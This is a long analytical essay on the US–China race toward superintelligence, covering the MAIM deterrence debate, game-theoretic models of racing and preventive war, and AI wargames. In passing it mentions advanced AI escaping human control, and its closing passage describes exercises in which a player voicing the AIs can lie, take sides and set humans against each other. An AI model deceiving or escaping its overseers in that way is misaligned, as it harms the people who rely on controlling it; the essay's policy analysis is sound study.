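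China might hold back because it fears American retaliation or hopes to catch up by copying and theft. Attacking another country's civilian data centres would also break today's norms. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms change with strategic realities, and that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. But governments accepted nuclear deterrence after seeing what the bomb could do, while MAIM requires them to change their minds about superintelligence before anyone has built it.

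Delaney also puts the chance that America would then back down at 60%. American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and a settlement that left both countries as great powers would give Washington most of what it wants. China would probably offer to slow down too if it were frightened enough to attack. But China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little, so American leaders might think it was bluffing, and they might also fear looking weak.

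Multiplied together, his figures give

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25,

or about a 25% chance that sabotage makes America give up its bid. The same figures imply something that Delaney doesn't calculate. The chance that China's sabotage causes a serious delay and America refuses to back down is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.17.

This outcome would not necessarily lead to war, since America might move its AI to safer sites instead of hitting back. But it is two-thirds as likely as the outcome MAIM's supporters want. The calculation also leaves out the case they would like best, in which the threat works and nobody has to carry it out.

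### Can a rival see the danger coming?

A government can't stop a dangerous project if it doesn't know about it. Satellites and trade records reveal data centres and chips, but Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), points out that better algorithms can matter as much and are much harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals, and senior American officials said they were surprised. A spy agency could also mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might think that it was racing for superintelligence and attack.

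Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is only partly convincing, because a policy of attacking at a threshold adds to the danger by giving each country a standing reason to act on a bad estimate.

Hendrycks and Khoja also answer that countries will accept inspections because the alternative is sabotage. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), had already objected that this is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make countries accept inspections, but a country can't credibly threaten a project it needs inspections to detect. It could threaten something unrelated to AI instead, but the target would see that as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that governments seldom agree to intrusive inspections without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage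 might be one.

### Where is the threshold?

The clearest threshold for sabotage that MAIM's supporters have proposed is a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help. MIRI's Abecassis thinks this is dangerously late, because superintelligence might follow too quickly for anyone to respond. He also expects AI's share of the research to grow smoothly, so no single month would stand out as the time to attack. A ban on AIs built for research wouldn't help much, since any model that gets better at programming will probably get better at AI research too.

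Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that a threshold doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how bad the attack would have to be, but no rival has brought down the American power grid.

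But everyone would know if the grid went down, and a government can deter an obvious event even if it is vague about how it would respond. Something that happens gradually inside a private company is much harder to deter, when even the company's own staff might disagree about whether it has happened. Abecassis would therefore set the threshold much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the amount of compute in one place. Inspectors could check this more easily, but the world would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

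### Would sabotage work, and would the victim hit back?

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it, because developers can restart from a saved copy of their model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, identified a deeper problem, which is that a country loses its project whether it obeys the threat or ignores it and is sabotaged. If disobeying leaves a country no worse off than obeying, it might as well continue the project and hope to avoid sabotage.

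Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to race. The rival would have to spend time and money on protection, and might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. A rival that carried on despite repeated warnings would also have shown hostile intentions. These are real benefits, but Hendrycks and Khoja are now claiming that sabotage slows a race, not that fear of sabotage prevents one. To deter a determined rival, the saboteur would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis thinks such threats of punishment are more likely to get out of control.

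Missiles are also a large step up from cyberattacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats physical attacks as a last resort. But if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns they could, only missiles would be left. Critics at RAND doubt that even missiles would work. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja assume a few huge, fragile sites, so the disagreement is partly about how widely companies will spread their chips.

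The victim might also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite America's 2018 nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might reasonably prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, or even on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage, because the damage alone can deter. That explains how sabotage might discourage a project, but not why the victim wouldn't retaliate. Anonymous sabotage would lower the risk of reprisals, but it would also undermine the escalation ladder, because a warning is not much use if the victim doesn't know who sent it or mistakes it for a software fault.

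### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven points:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | AI progress that a rival judges too dangerous |
| Warning | Governments can see missiles coming | Algorithms and hidden sites are hard to see |
| Identifying the attacker | Usually easy | Often hard, especially after a cyberattack |
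| Surviving a first strike | Enough weapons survive to strike back | Nobody knows what would survive an AI-enabled attack |
| Effect of the response | Almost certain devastation | Possibly only a delay |
| Control | Warheads don't launch themselves | Advanced AI might escape human control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few officials have accepted any rules |

Hendrycks and Khoja think this comparison holds MAIM to the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence has survived despite some strain on its assumptions, and MAIM has to last only some years, until governments can build something more stable. A nuclear power threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas under MAIM a country threatens to wreck its rival's project before the rival can finish it.

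This difference affects stability more than any other in the table. A country whose nuclear weapons would survive a first strike can wait, because it will still be able to respond later, but a would-be saboteur may lose its chance by waiting. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues point out that a country which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could probably stop the attack. The leader therefore has a reason to speed up, and its rival has a reason to strike early. In his AI Frontiers essay, Arnold describes how this could escalate, with each side planning to attack because it expects the other to. Mazarr concludes that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

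Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM "preemption" and compare it with America's efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. By RAND's definition, most of MAIM would be preventive rather than preemptive. The comparison with Iran is also less reassuring than they suggest, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and the campaign against it went from sabotage to air strikes.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives two conditions for a stable balance: each side must be able to see enough of the other's AI development and to sabotage it. Both abilities could disappear as companies improve their security. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that, without cooperative measures, rational states would be bound to escalate, and that a country such as Russia, with little AI of its own, might even choose preventive war. Their case for stability therefore depends on communication and inspections as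 well as on the threat of sabotage. Formal models are needed to examine whether restraint would be each side's best choice under those conditions.

### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite policy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. America and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. America would watch Chinese AI closely and invest enough not to fall far behind. Above all, it would disperse and protect its data centres, strengthen its infrastructure and prepare society to keep functioning during an attack. An attacker would then gain little by striking first and would still face retaliation.

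Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. New discoveries would take years to test and manufacture, so no country would suddenly be able to dominate the rest. He is more worried about a series of separate disasters, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen or an AI that slips out of control. Bombing a rival's data centres would do little to prevent these disasters, while better defences would help no matter who caused them.

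*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI systems harder to knock out instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Mueller and Mazarr both worked on RAND's earlier critique of MAIM, so these two proposals are closely related.

The two camps disagree most directly about protecting data centres. Mazarr wants to protect them so that nobody is tempted to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a secretive and heavily protected race would cause panic, because a country that could no longer sabotage its rival might see war as its only option. Mazarr is probably right if progress is gradual. But if a lead of a few months could become decisive, American promises would do little to reassure China, and well-protected American data centres would make China's position worse. Mazarr accepts that a single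 dramatic threshold could change his conclusion. He also says that promises alone would not be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little.

### A false alarm

A hypothetical case shows how MAIM might handle a mistake. Suppose that America and China have both promised to sabotage any project in which AIs do AI research without people. Chinese intelligence then reports that an American company has trained a model that does this. The report is wrong. People at the company still choose every experiment. The spies noticed extra chips, but the company bought them to serve more customers.

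Something like this first step has already happened. According to Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (2026), in spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report that wrongly indicated a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

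In the invented case, Chinese analysts might find the mistake by checking a second source. But if the report is right, America gets closer to superintelligence every week they spend checking. So Beijing asks Washington for an explanation, and Washington says the training run is ordinary, as it would if it were guilty. Inspectors could settle the question if the two countries had already agreed on how to let them in. Otherwise, American officials would have to show their most valuable model to Chinese visitors in the middle of a crisis.

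Beijing next orders covert sabotage, which ruins several weeks of training. If the company blames a technical fault and starts again, Chinese leaders think that America has ignored a warning. If it discovers the sabotage, it improves its security. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a rival's decision to protect its project despite repeated warnings as "ample confirmation" of hostile intentions, but here the company is protecting itself because China sabotaged it.

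China then announces that it will continue its cyberattacks until the project stops. America could end the crisis by shutting down the training run in front of inspectors, but it would lose some months of work, and the President would have to give in publicly to a false accusation, since the project China suspects never existed. If he retaliates against Chinese data centres instead, Beijing may think he is trying to secure America's lead, and each side has more reason to fear that the other will strike first. Finally, Chinese missiles destroy a data centre and kill Americans on American soil. Both governments might still stop there, since China has destroyed the data centre it feared. If they don't, the two nuclear powers are at war.

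There are five points at which the crisis could end: the check, the request for an explanation, the covert sabotage, the open cyberattacks and the missile strike. If each had a 50% chance of ending it, the chance of war would be

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03,

or about 3%. But MAIM would have to last for years, and there could be many false alarms. Ten independent ones would bring the chance of at least one war to about 27%. Now suppose that inspections agreed in advance gave the request for an explanation a 90% chance of ending the crisis. The risk from ten alarms would fall to about 6%. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show how much depends on arranging inspections before the first alarm.

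## Mathematical models of racing and striking first

The false-alarm calculation treats each stage of a crisis as a matter of chance. But governments choose what to do, and each one's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists study this by giving each player a payoff for every combination of choices, which is a number for how good the outcome is for that player. A combination is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own choice, though the outcome may still be bad for both.

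The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, applies it to the United States and China. In a version with invented numbers, each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage each other. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each does better by committing sabotage, whether its rival cooperates (4 instead of 3) or not (1 instead of 0), so both choose it and get 1. In Root's model, too, the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage will be enough, but in this game both countries carry it out.

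Root then adds the possibilities that AGI suddenly produces "wonder weapons", that the countries play many rounds, and that either strikes pre-emptively. Each makes the competition fiercer and less stable. The result can change only once the model includes catastrophic risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems. These risks could give both countries a reason to cooperate, at least to stop AGI from spreading.

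Repetition makes things worse if an advantage won in one round carries over to the next, because each country then has more to lose by falling behind early. This is surprising, since a country that expects to meet its rival again can usually punish cheating.

### The choice to accelerate

In the other RAND model, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives a payoff of A. The other can still adopt the technology later and receives a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophes such as new weapons, war or loss of control over the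 AI.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth

(0.5 − x)(A − B).

The result depends on whether this gain is larger than c. For example, with the invented values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2. The table gives the first country's payoff followed by the second's, for a small danger and a larger one.

| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
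|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Only the first accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Only the second accelerates | 3, 7 | 1, 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

When c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 instead of the 6 they would get if both held back. When c is 3, a country whose rival holds back gets 6 by holding back too and only 5 by accelerating, so mutual restraint is now an equilibrium. But mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium, because a country whose rival accelerates would get only 1 by holding back.

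Greater danger doesn't remove this second equilibrium, even if c is enormous. Once one country accelerates, both face the catastrophe, so the other's choice affects only who gets AGI first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a similar result, in which the cost of a disaster doesn't affect the decision to deploy AGI. In a nuclear standoff, waiting helps to keep the peace, so leaders become more reluctant to strike as weapons become more destructive. In the paper's AGI race, waiting does nothing to prevent a disaster, and the country that comes second gets almost nothing.

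Few governments would be certain that their rival was accelerating, however. Suppose a country thinks there is a probability r that its rival will hold back. Abraham and colleagues' payoffs imply that it should hold back too if

r > (0.5 − x)(A − B) ÷ c.

The country has to be more than two-thirds confident in its rival when c is 3, but only 20% confident when c is 10. Evidence of danger therefore reduces the trust a country needs in order to hold back, and inspections can provide some of that trust.

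Several writers think the danger is already large enough to make restraint rational. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. These assumptions might lead America to race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they also make a race so likely to end in war or loss of control that the countries face a "trust dilemma" instead of a prisoner's dilemma. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, suggest that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Even if they are right about the danger, in RAND's model that danger makes restraint possible but not certain.

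### Restraint over many rounds

Abraham and colleagues also let the race last for many rounds. In each round AGI may arrive and end the game. If it doesn't, the countries earn something from ordinary AI. Call the chance that AGI arrives in a round h. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

[(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] × h ÷ (1 − h) < C − F,

where C is what a country earns per round if both hold back, and F is what it earns if it accelerates alone.

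With the earlier numbers and c = 1, the bracket equals 1. C then has to exceed F by only about 0.11 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, but by 1 if the chance is 50%. Restraint that is stable while AGI is distant could therefore break down as AGI gets closer, although the model keeps the chance constant. It is also unclear whether C exceeds F at all, because a country whose companies race ahead might earn more even before AGI arrives.

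The threat of punishment can help both countries hold back. They could agree to show restraint until one accelerates, after which both would accelerate permanently. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and mutual restraint has a higher payoff per round than mutual acceleration, neither gains by cheating. But this works only if each can detect the other's cheating.

### When the losing side attacks

A country that is losing the race might also go to war. The condition for this follows from Fearon's and Powell's work on commitment problems. Let everything the two countries are competing for be worth 1. The country that is behind would win a war now with probability p, and fighting would cost it c, which from now on means the cost of war. War is therefore worth p − c to it. If it expects to get a share s by waiting, it attacks when

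p − c > s.

Because of the commitment problem, s includes only what the lagging country expects to receive, whatever the leader promises. The leader could make some concessions in advance, but it can't hand over gains it doesn't have yet.

The size of the shift in power matters too. Suppose that the country behind will have only a probability p′ of winning a later war, and that a later settlement will give it a share equal to p′. It then attacks now if

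p − p′ > c,

or in words, if its chance of winning will fall by more than the cost of fighting. Powell emphasises shifts that are rapid as well as large. If power shifts slowly, the stronger country has time to make concessions along the way.

An invented example shows how this might apply to AI. Let p = 0.4 and c = 0.25, so that war is worth 0.15 to the country behind. Its rival's AI project will bring total dominance with probability q and leave the country behind with nothing. Otherwise, the two will split everything evenly. Waiting is then worth

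s = 0.5(1 − q),

and an attack pays if 0.15 > 0.5(1 − q), which means that q is above 0.7. At q = 0.5, waiting is worth 0.25 and the country stays at peace. At q = 0.9, waiting is worth only 0.05 and it attacks.

The threshold rises quickly with the cost of war, c. If c rises to 0.35, q has to exceed 0.9, and if c reaches 0.4, the country never gains by attacking. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons, which suggests that p is low for a conventional attack and c is very high for a nuclear one.

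### What a guarantee would have to do

Now suppose that the country behind could count on a share of 0.15 even if its rival became dominant. Waiting would be worth

s = 0.5(1 − q) + 0.15q,

which never falls below 0.15. The motive to attack disappears at every value of q. The country would give up 85% of what was at stake in the worst case and still have no reason to fight.

The hard part is making the guarantee believable. If the country thought there was only a 50% chance that its rival would keep the promise, it would value the guarantee at 0.075 and attack once q passed about 0.82, which is still better than 0.7. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how America could commit itself not to trample its adversaries, comes to a compatible conclusion. If adversaries were very confident that America would become dominant and exploit its dominance, reassuring them would be difficult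 and might require technical breakthroughs. If they were less sure, even imperfect reassurance could keep them below the threshold for attacking.

A better second place also makes racing less attractive. In the RAND example with c = 1, raising B from 2 to 7 cuts the gain from accelerating alone to 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. This is less than c, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium.

But a share that prevents an attack may be too small to win agreement to a treaty. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will reject any deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. In the example, permanent second place with a secure share of 0.15 would be enough to prevent war. Both claims can be true because China could also refuse the deal and keep racing, an option the simple model leaves out.

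### How likely is dominance?

Fearon himself doubts that AI would bring the kind of dominance that makes preventive war attractive. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a country with AGI would still be vulnerable to nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

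A country could escape this vulnerability only by destroying all its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or by building a nearly perfect defence. Destroying the weapons would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads in an operation nobody could test beforehand. A defence would have to stop more than missiles, since an enemy could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders.

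If he is right, q is low and a preventive attack makes little sense. At q = 0.2, waiting is worth 0.40 and war only 0.15. But leaders act on their own estimate of q. In another chapter of the same volume, Miles Brundage warns that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, so a government might think it had very little time to act. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop ideas about deterrence and ways to reassure each other.

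Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is less likely than one that comes from mutual fear during a crisis. To model a pre-emptive attack, suppose that whichever side strikes first wins the prize with probability f, and that each side loses the equivalent of 0.25 of the prize by fighting. Each will then keep the peace only if it gets at least f − 0.25. If f is 0.7, each needs 0.45, and an even split satisfies both. If f is 0.8, each needs 0.55, and no division can give both that much. War can therefore break out even when neither country is in long-term decline. Striking first suddenly shifts power to the attacker, which is why Powell could trace preventive and pre-emptive wars to the same mechanism.

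### What the models leave out

All these calculations treat a country as a single decision-maker, but its leader may not bear the full cost of a war and may fear losing office after a humiliating settlement. If the leader in the preventive-war example counted only 0.10 of the 0.25 cost, war would seem worth 0.30, and he would attack once q passed 0.4.

Abraham and colleagues also assume governments direct their companies. An American government that wanted to slow down would have to restrain several competing firms. China might also mistake one firm's rush to beat its domestic rivals for a national bid for dominance. Having several firms could also discourage an attack, because destroying one firm's data centres would leave the others' running.

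Misperception could start a war that neither side's real position justified. If the true value of q were 0.5 but the country behind believed it was 0.8, that country would attack even though waiting was worth more. In RAND's model, both countries also see the same danger. If instead one thought c was 3 and the other thought it was 1, the less worried country would accelerate. The more worried one, seeing this, would do better to accelerate too, so persuading only one government of the danger would not be enough to prevent a race.

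The preventive-war condition treats war as a single event that settles everything. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the usual theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. They model war as a series of battles, with chances to negotiate a settlement throughout. Their objection is especially strong for AI. If the leader could rebuild its data centres in a year, a successful strike would only postpone the problem, so p would have to mean the chance of removing the threat for good.

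The simple condition also assumes that whoever builds the AI controls it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leader loses control and both countries get nothing, and that a successful attack would prevent this. Waiting is then worth only 80% as much, and the country behind attacks once q passes 0.625 instead of 0.7. Even a fully credible guarantee of 0.15 is worth only 0.12 to it, because the leader can't make promises on behalf of an AI that it doesn't control. But the leader would also get nothing if it lost control, so it has its own reason to slow down.

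## Role-play games about the race to advanced AI

People who play the leaders of a country in role-play games rarely slow down its AI development, although the risk of losing control of the AI gives them a reason to in theory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising and found that no team had put off using its most advanced AI because the AI might be unsafe. The facilitator had offered teams that choice in almost every game, and many of the players already knew the arguments about AI safety.

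Role-play can include bluffing, broken promises and allies who hide their actions from each other, all of which the mathematical models leave out. But a designer still writes the rules, and may have built in the conflict unintentionally. Intelligence Rising, the AI Futures Project's exercises and RAND's crisis meetings all deal with a race between the United States and China, but they give their players very different roles. Comparing them helps to distinguish the players' own choices from behavior the rules force on them.

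### How Intelligence Rising works

The game usually has four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. Most sessions in the study had 8 to 12 players. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*.

Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, then choose their moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator works out all the results at once. Each team gets only two policy actions a turn, but these can be almost anything, from offering visas to researchers to blockading an island. It also divides its research effort among AI projects, and it can keep its actions or research secret from the other teams.

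A "technology tree" shows which discoveries lead to which others. The version used for the study has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex settings. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. New AI products also create "concerns", such as disinformation or mass unemployment, which the teams can deal with or ignore.

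The facilitator tracks each team's budget and three kinds of power. Hard power is military, cyber power covers hacking and defence against it, and soft power is influence. These scores and a dice roll help settle whether a contested action succeeds. A score for global stability starts at 7 out of 10, and in one example it has dropped to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

Each team has its own conditions for victory, and some outcomes count as a loss for everyone. A team that deploys transformative AI rolls dice to find out whether the AI is safe. If several teams deploy it, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe AI gives the whole world a bad ending.

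### A game, turn by turn

The following game is invented, but most of the moves come from examples that Gruetzemacher and colleagues give. The teams are the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent.

In the first turn, everyone collects resources. The United States offers more visas to AI researchers, and China invests in chip factories. Alphabet opens research centres in Europe and Africa, while Tencent recruits through its video games. Stability is at 7.

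In the second turn, Alphabet's new products spread disinformation and put people out of work. The American government uses one of its two actions on disinformation and the other on the coming election, so it has none left to address unemployment. It still loses the election, and the new president drops a plan to share safety research with China.

In the third turn, China secretly hacks Alphabet and copies some of its research. The US government asks Alphabet to develop autonomous weapons, and Alphabet agrees in exchange for lighter regulation. Stability has fallen to 4, although neither government has openly attacked the other.

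In the fourth turn, China blockades Taiwan's chip exports. Research at Alphabet slows but doesn't stop. The Americans send warships, nobody fires, and stability drops to 2.

In the fifth and last turn, the two governments hurriedly agree to stop work on transformative AI until they can show that it is safe. The facilitator then asks each team in secret whether it will comply, and Alphabet says no. Chinese hackers discover this, and China and Tencent launch a joint cyberattack to stop Alphabet's project. A dice roll makes the attack a partial success. They fail to stop the project but steal a copy of the AI, and Alphabet and Tencent both deploy it.

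Suppose Alphabet's version has an 80% chance of being safe and Tencent's, which its engineers have had no time to study, has a 60% chance. The chance that both are safe is

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48,

or slightly worse than a coin toss. The attack has made things worse for China too, since the world now depends on two rolls instead of one.

### What the players did

Three facilitators ran the 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours of play. To write the study, each facilitator listed what they had learned. A fourth author, who had not run any of the games, then led a session in which the facilitators grouped these lessons into themes.

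In "quite a few games", the side that was behind in technology attacked to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. Teams nearly always took sides by nationality. The Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns planning together around one table, although nobody had told them to. American companies usually sided with their government too, but they wanted favours in return and were much more likely to deceive it.

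"Attack" here covers a wide range of actions. The study's example is a cyber operation by China and Tencent against Alphabet. Other games included troop deployments, autonomous weapons and, in a few cases, nuclear weapons. The facilitators don't give the exact number. If "a few" means three or four, players used nuclear weapons in 7–9% of the games, which is close to the 8% that Reid Pauly found in American games from the Cold War, though the similarity may well be a coincidence.

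The facilitators think the side in second place feels justified in attacking because nothing guarantees its independence once its rival has transformative AI. Fearon described this preventive motive, and players seem to arrive at it without having read his work. Running the games made the facilitators much more worried about a war over AI.

They also noticed that China was more likely to attack when both governments left their companies alone. American companies then tended to pull ahead and neglect safety, and China sometimes responded with force. It did so more often when the race had narrowed to two American companies.

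Cyberattacks were much more common than military ones, and they often decided the game. Late in a game, one side surprisingly often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, so the AI leader could have its advantage stolen in the final minutes. The facilitators also found that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up armed forces. They suggest this is because teams build armies in public but can prepare cyberattacks in secret. Similarly, in the novel *2034*, the Americans suffer a disaster at sea because they don't know what Chinese hackers can do.

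Taiwan came up often but seldom determined who won. In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan mainly because of compute, aiming to take over TSMC's factories. The invasion set American companies back a long way and sometimes helped China, if China could restart the factories. AI progress slowed but did not stop, and the United States and China trusted each other even less afterwards.

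More than one team often reached transformative AI on the final turn, so the feared monopoly did not appear in those games. This weakens the reason for attacking, but a team in second place can't know in advance whether it will catch up. If it waits, it may find out too late that it won't.

### Who was playing China?

Players who represented China took AI safety at least as seriously as those who represented the United States. When China "won", the teams had often done as much as they could to make AI safe. The facilitators describe China in the games as more consistent and predictable than the United States, where elections kept interrupting long-term plans.

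This is better evidence of how Westerners imagine China than of how China would behave. Of the 43 games, 21 were for groups in Britain, seven were for groups in the United States, eight were fully remote, and none was for a group in China. The players, mostly Europeans and Americans, were more comfortable in Western roles. Many came from circles that worry about AI risk. For instance, all five conference games were held at events of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as one of its main concerns. Players like these, assigned to play the Chinese government and unsure what Beijing wants, might do what seems sensible to them.

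In the games, earlier agreements tended to collapse when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios in 2025 that the race is "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". The same caution applies to this finding, because the study reports that even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, so their Republican presidents may have been caricatures.

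### Why agreements failed

Good endings almost always required rivals to cooperate, but governments usually waited until the last turn to negotiate. Under time pressure, they seldom found terms that satisfied both sides. RAND saw something similar in its European exercises. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, and that governments had to rely on whatever the AI developer chose to tell them.

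In the few Intelligence Rising games that did produce a deal to slow down or to develop AI jointly, there was usually at least one cheat, and it was usually a team with a lot of research capacity. That sounds damning, but it doesn't take much dishonesty. If four parties sign a treaty and each has an 80% chance of keeping it, the chance that all four do is

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

So most four-party treaties would fail even though most signatories were honest. The facilitators make cheating harder if the teams have worked on verification. If each party's chance of complying rises to 95%, the chance that all four comply rises to about 81%.

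Teams did better when they agreed to pause before anyone had built AGI, because they then had time to check that their AI was safe, which often prevented a catastrophe. It isn't clear how many games went this way, and the facilitators call such caution "perhaps less realistic". Even when teams kept a well-verified agreement, the ending typically still depended on a dice roll.

After four years of these games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that the best outcomes often require a promise, made in advance, that both democratic and non-democratic governments will keep their independence whoever develops advanced AI first. They even grew more accepting of a Chinese victory on those terms, because they think it would be far better than a global catastrophe. The promise serves the same purpose as the guaranteed share in the simple model of preventive war and has the same weakness, which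 is that the winner could break it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues answer that the two countries would have to build the promise into the AI itself and inspect each other's work as they did so. They admit that states have never cooperated this closely on such sensitive technology.

### How far do the rules produce the conflict?

Some of the conflict comes from the rules. Soft, hard and cyber power all count towards victory, so a government that builds up its cyber forces may just be trying to win the game. The designers also intended companies to race ahead and cause trouble unless governments acted early. Governments get only two actions a turn, so one that is dealing with unemployment and an election has none left for a treaty. This probably helps explain why the facilitators found governments slow and reactive.

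They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, partly to challenge players' assumptions and partly to keep the geopolitics familiar. By 2024 they thought the faster pace had been surprisingly accurate. AI has advanced so quickly since then that the fast pace is no longer much of an objection to the game.

A more serious problem is that the session has to end. On the last turn, a team that delays its AI will never get to use it, and a team that breaks a treaty won't face its partners again. In RAND's model of a race over many rounds, countries can hold back because each fears what the other will do later. Teams on the final turn of a game have no later moves to fear, which could explain both the cheating and the refusal to delay an unsafe AI. But leaders in the middle of a real intelligence explosion might also believe they were on the last turn, in which case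 the game's ending would be realistic.

The facilitators had a lot of influence over the results. They designed the game, decided during play whether a government could nationalise a company and how safe a new AI was, and then wrote the study. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, and they regularly compared notes, so their three sets of memories aren't independent. The paper discloses these limits, but it mostly reports its findings in words such as "often" and "quite a few", so a reader can't tell in how many games the losing side attacked.

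Other wargames have similar problems. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, a War on the Rocks article, League and Dawson (2026) complain that even wargames meant as serious analysis seldom include enough control runs or tests of statistical significance. Most are run only a few times, and the players, the umpires and the game's structure all affect what happens.

Still, the rules don't explain everything. Nobody had to steal research, and players who gave speeches about safety were free to act on them. The designers could help settle the matter fairly cheaply by running twenty games under the present rules and twenty in which military and cyber power don't count towards victory, then publishing the number of attacks in each. They may already have material for a related comparison. In 2023 they added a "policy tree" of measures that governments could adopt, but they left the games that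 used it out of the study. If the losing side attacked less often in those games, that would suggest that some of the fighting happened because players couldn't think of a better option.

### The AI Futures Project's exercises

The AI Futures Project, which ran about 25 exercises while it was writing *AI 2027*, starts its games much closer to the arrival of superintelligence. In one of its later sessions, superintelligence was about nine months away. The players represented governments, AI companies and the AI safety community, and one of them played the AIs. That player drew the AIs' goals from a range that included loyal, hostile and mixed ones. Intelligence Rising uses dice to decide whether an AI is safe, whereas here the player of an AI with its own aims can lie, take sides and set the humans against each other.

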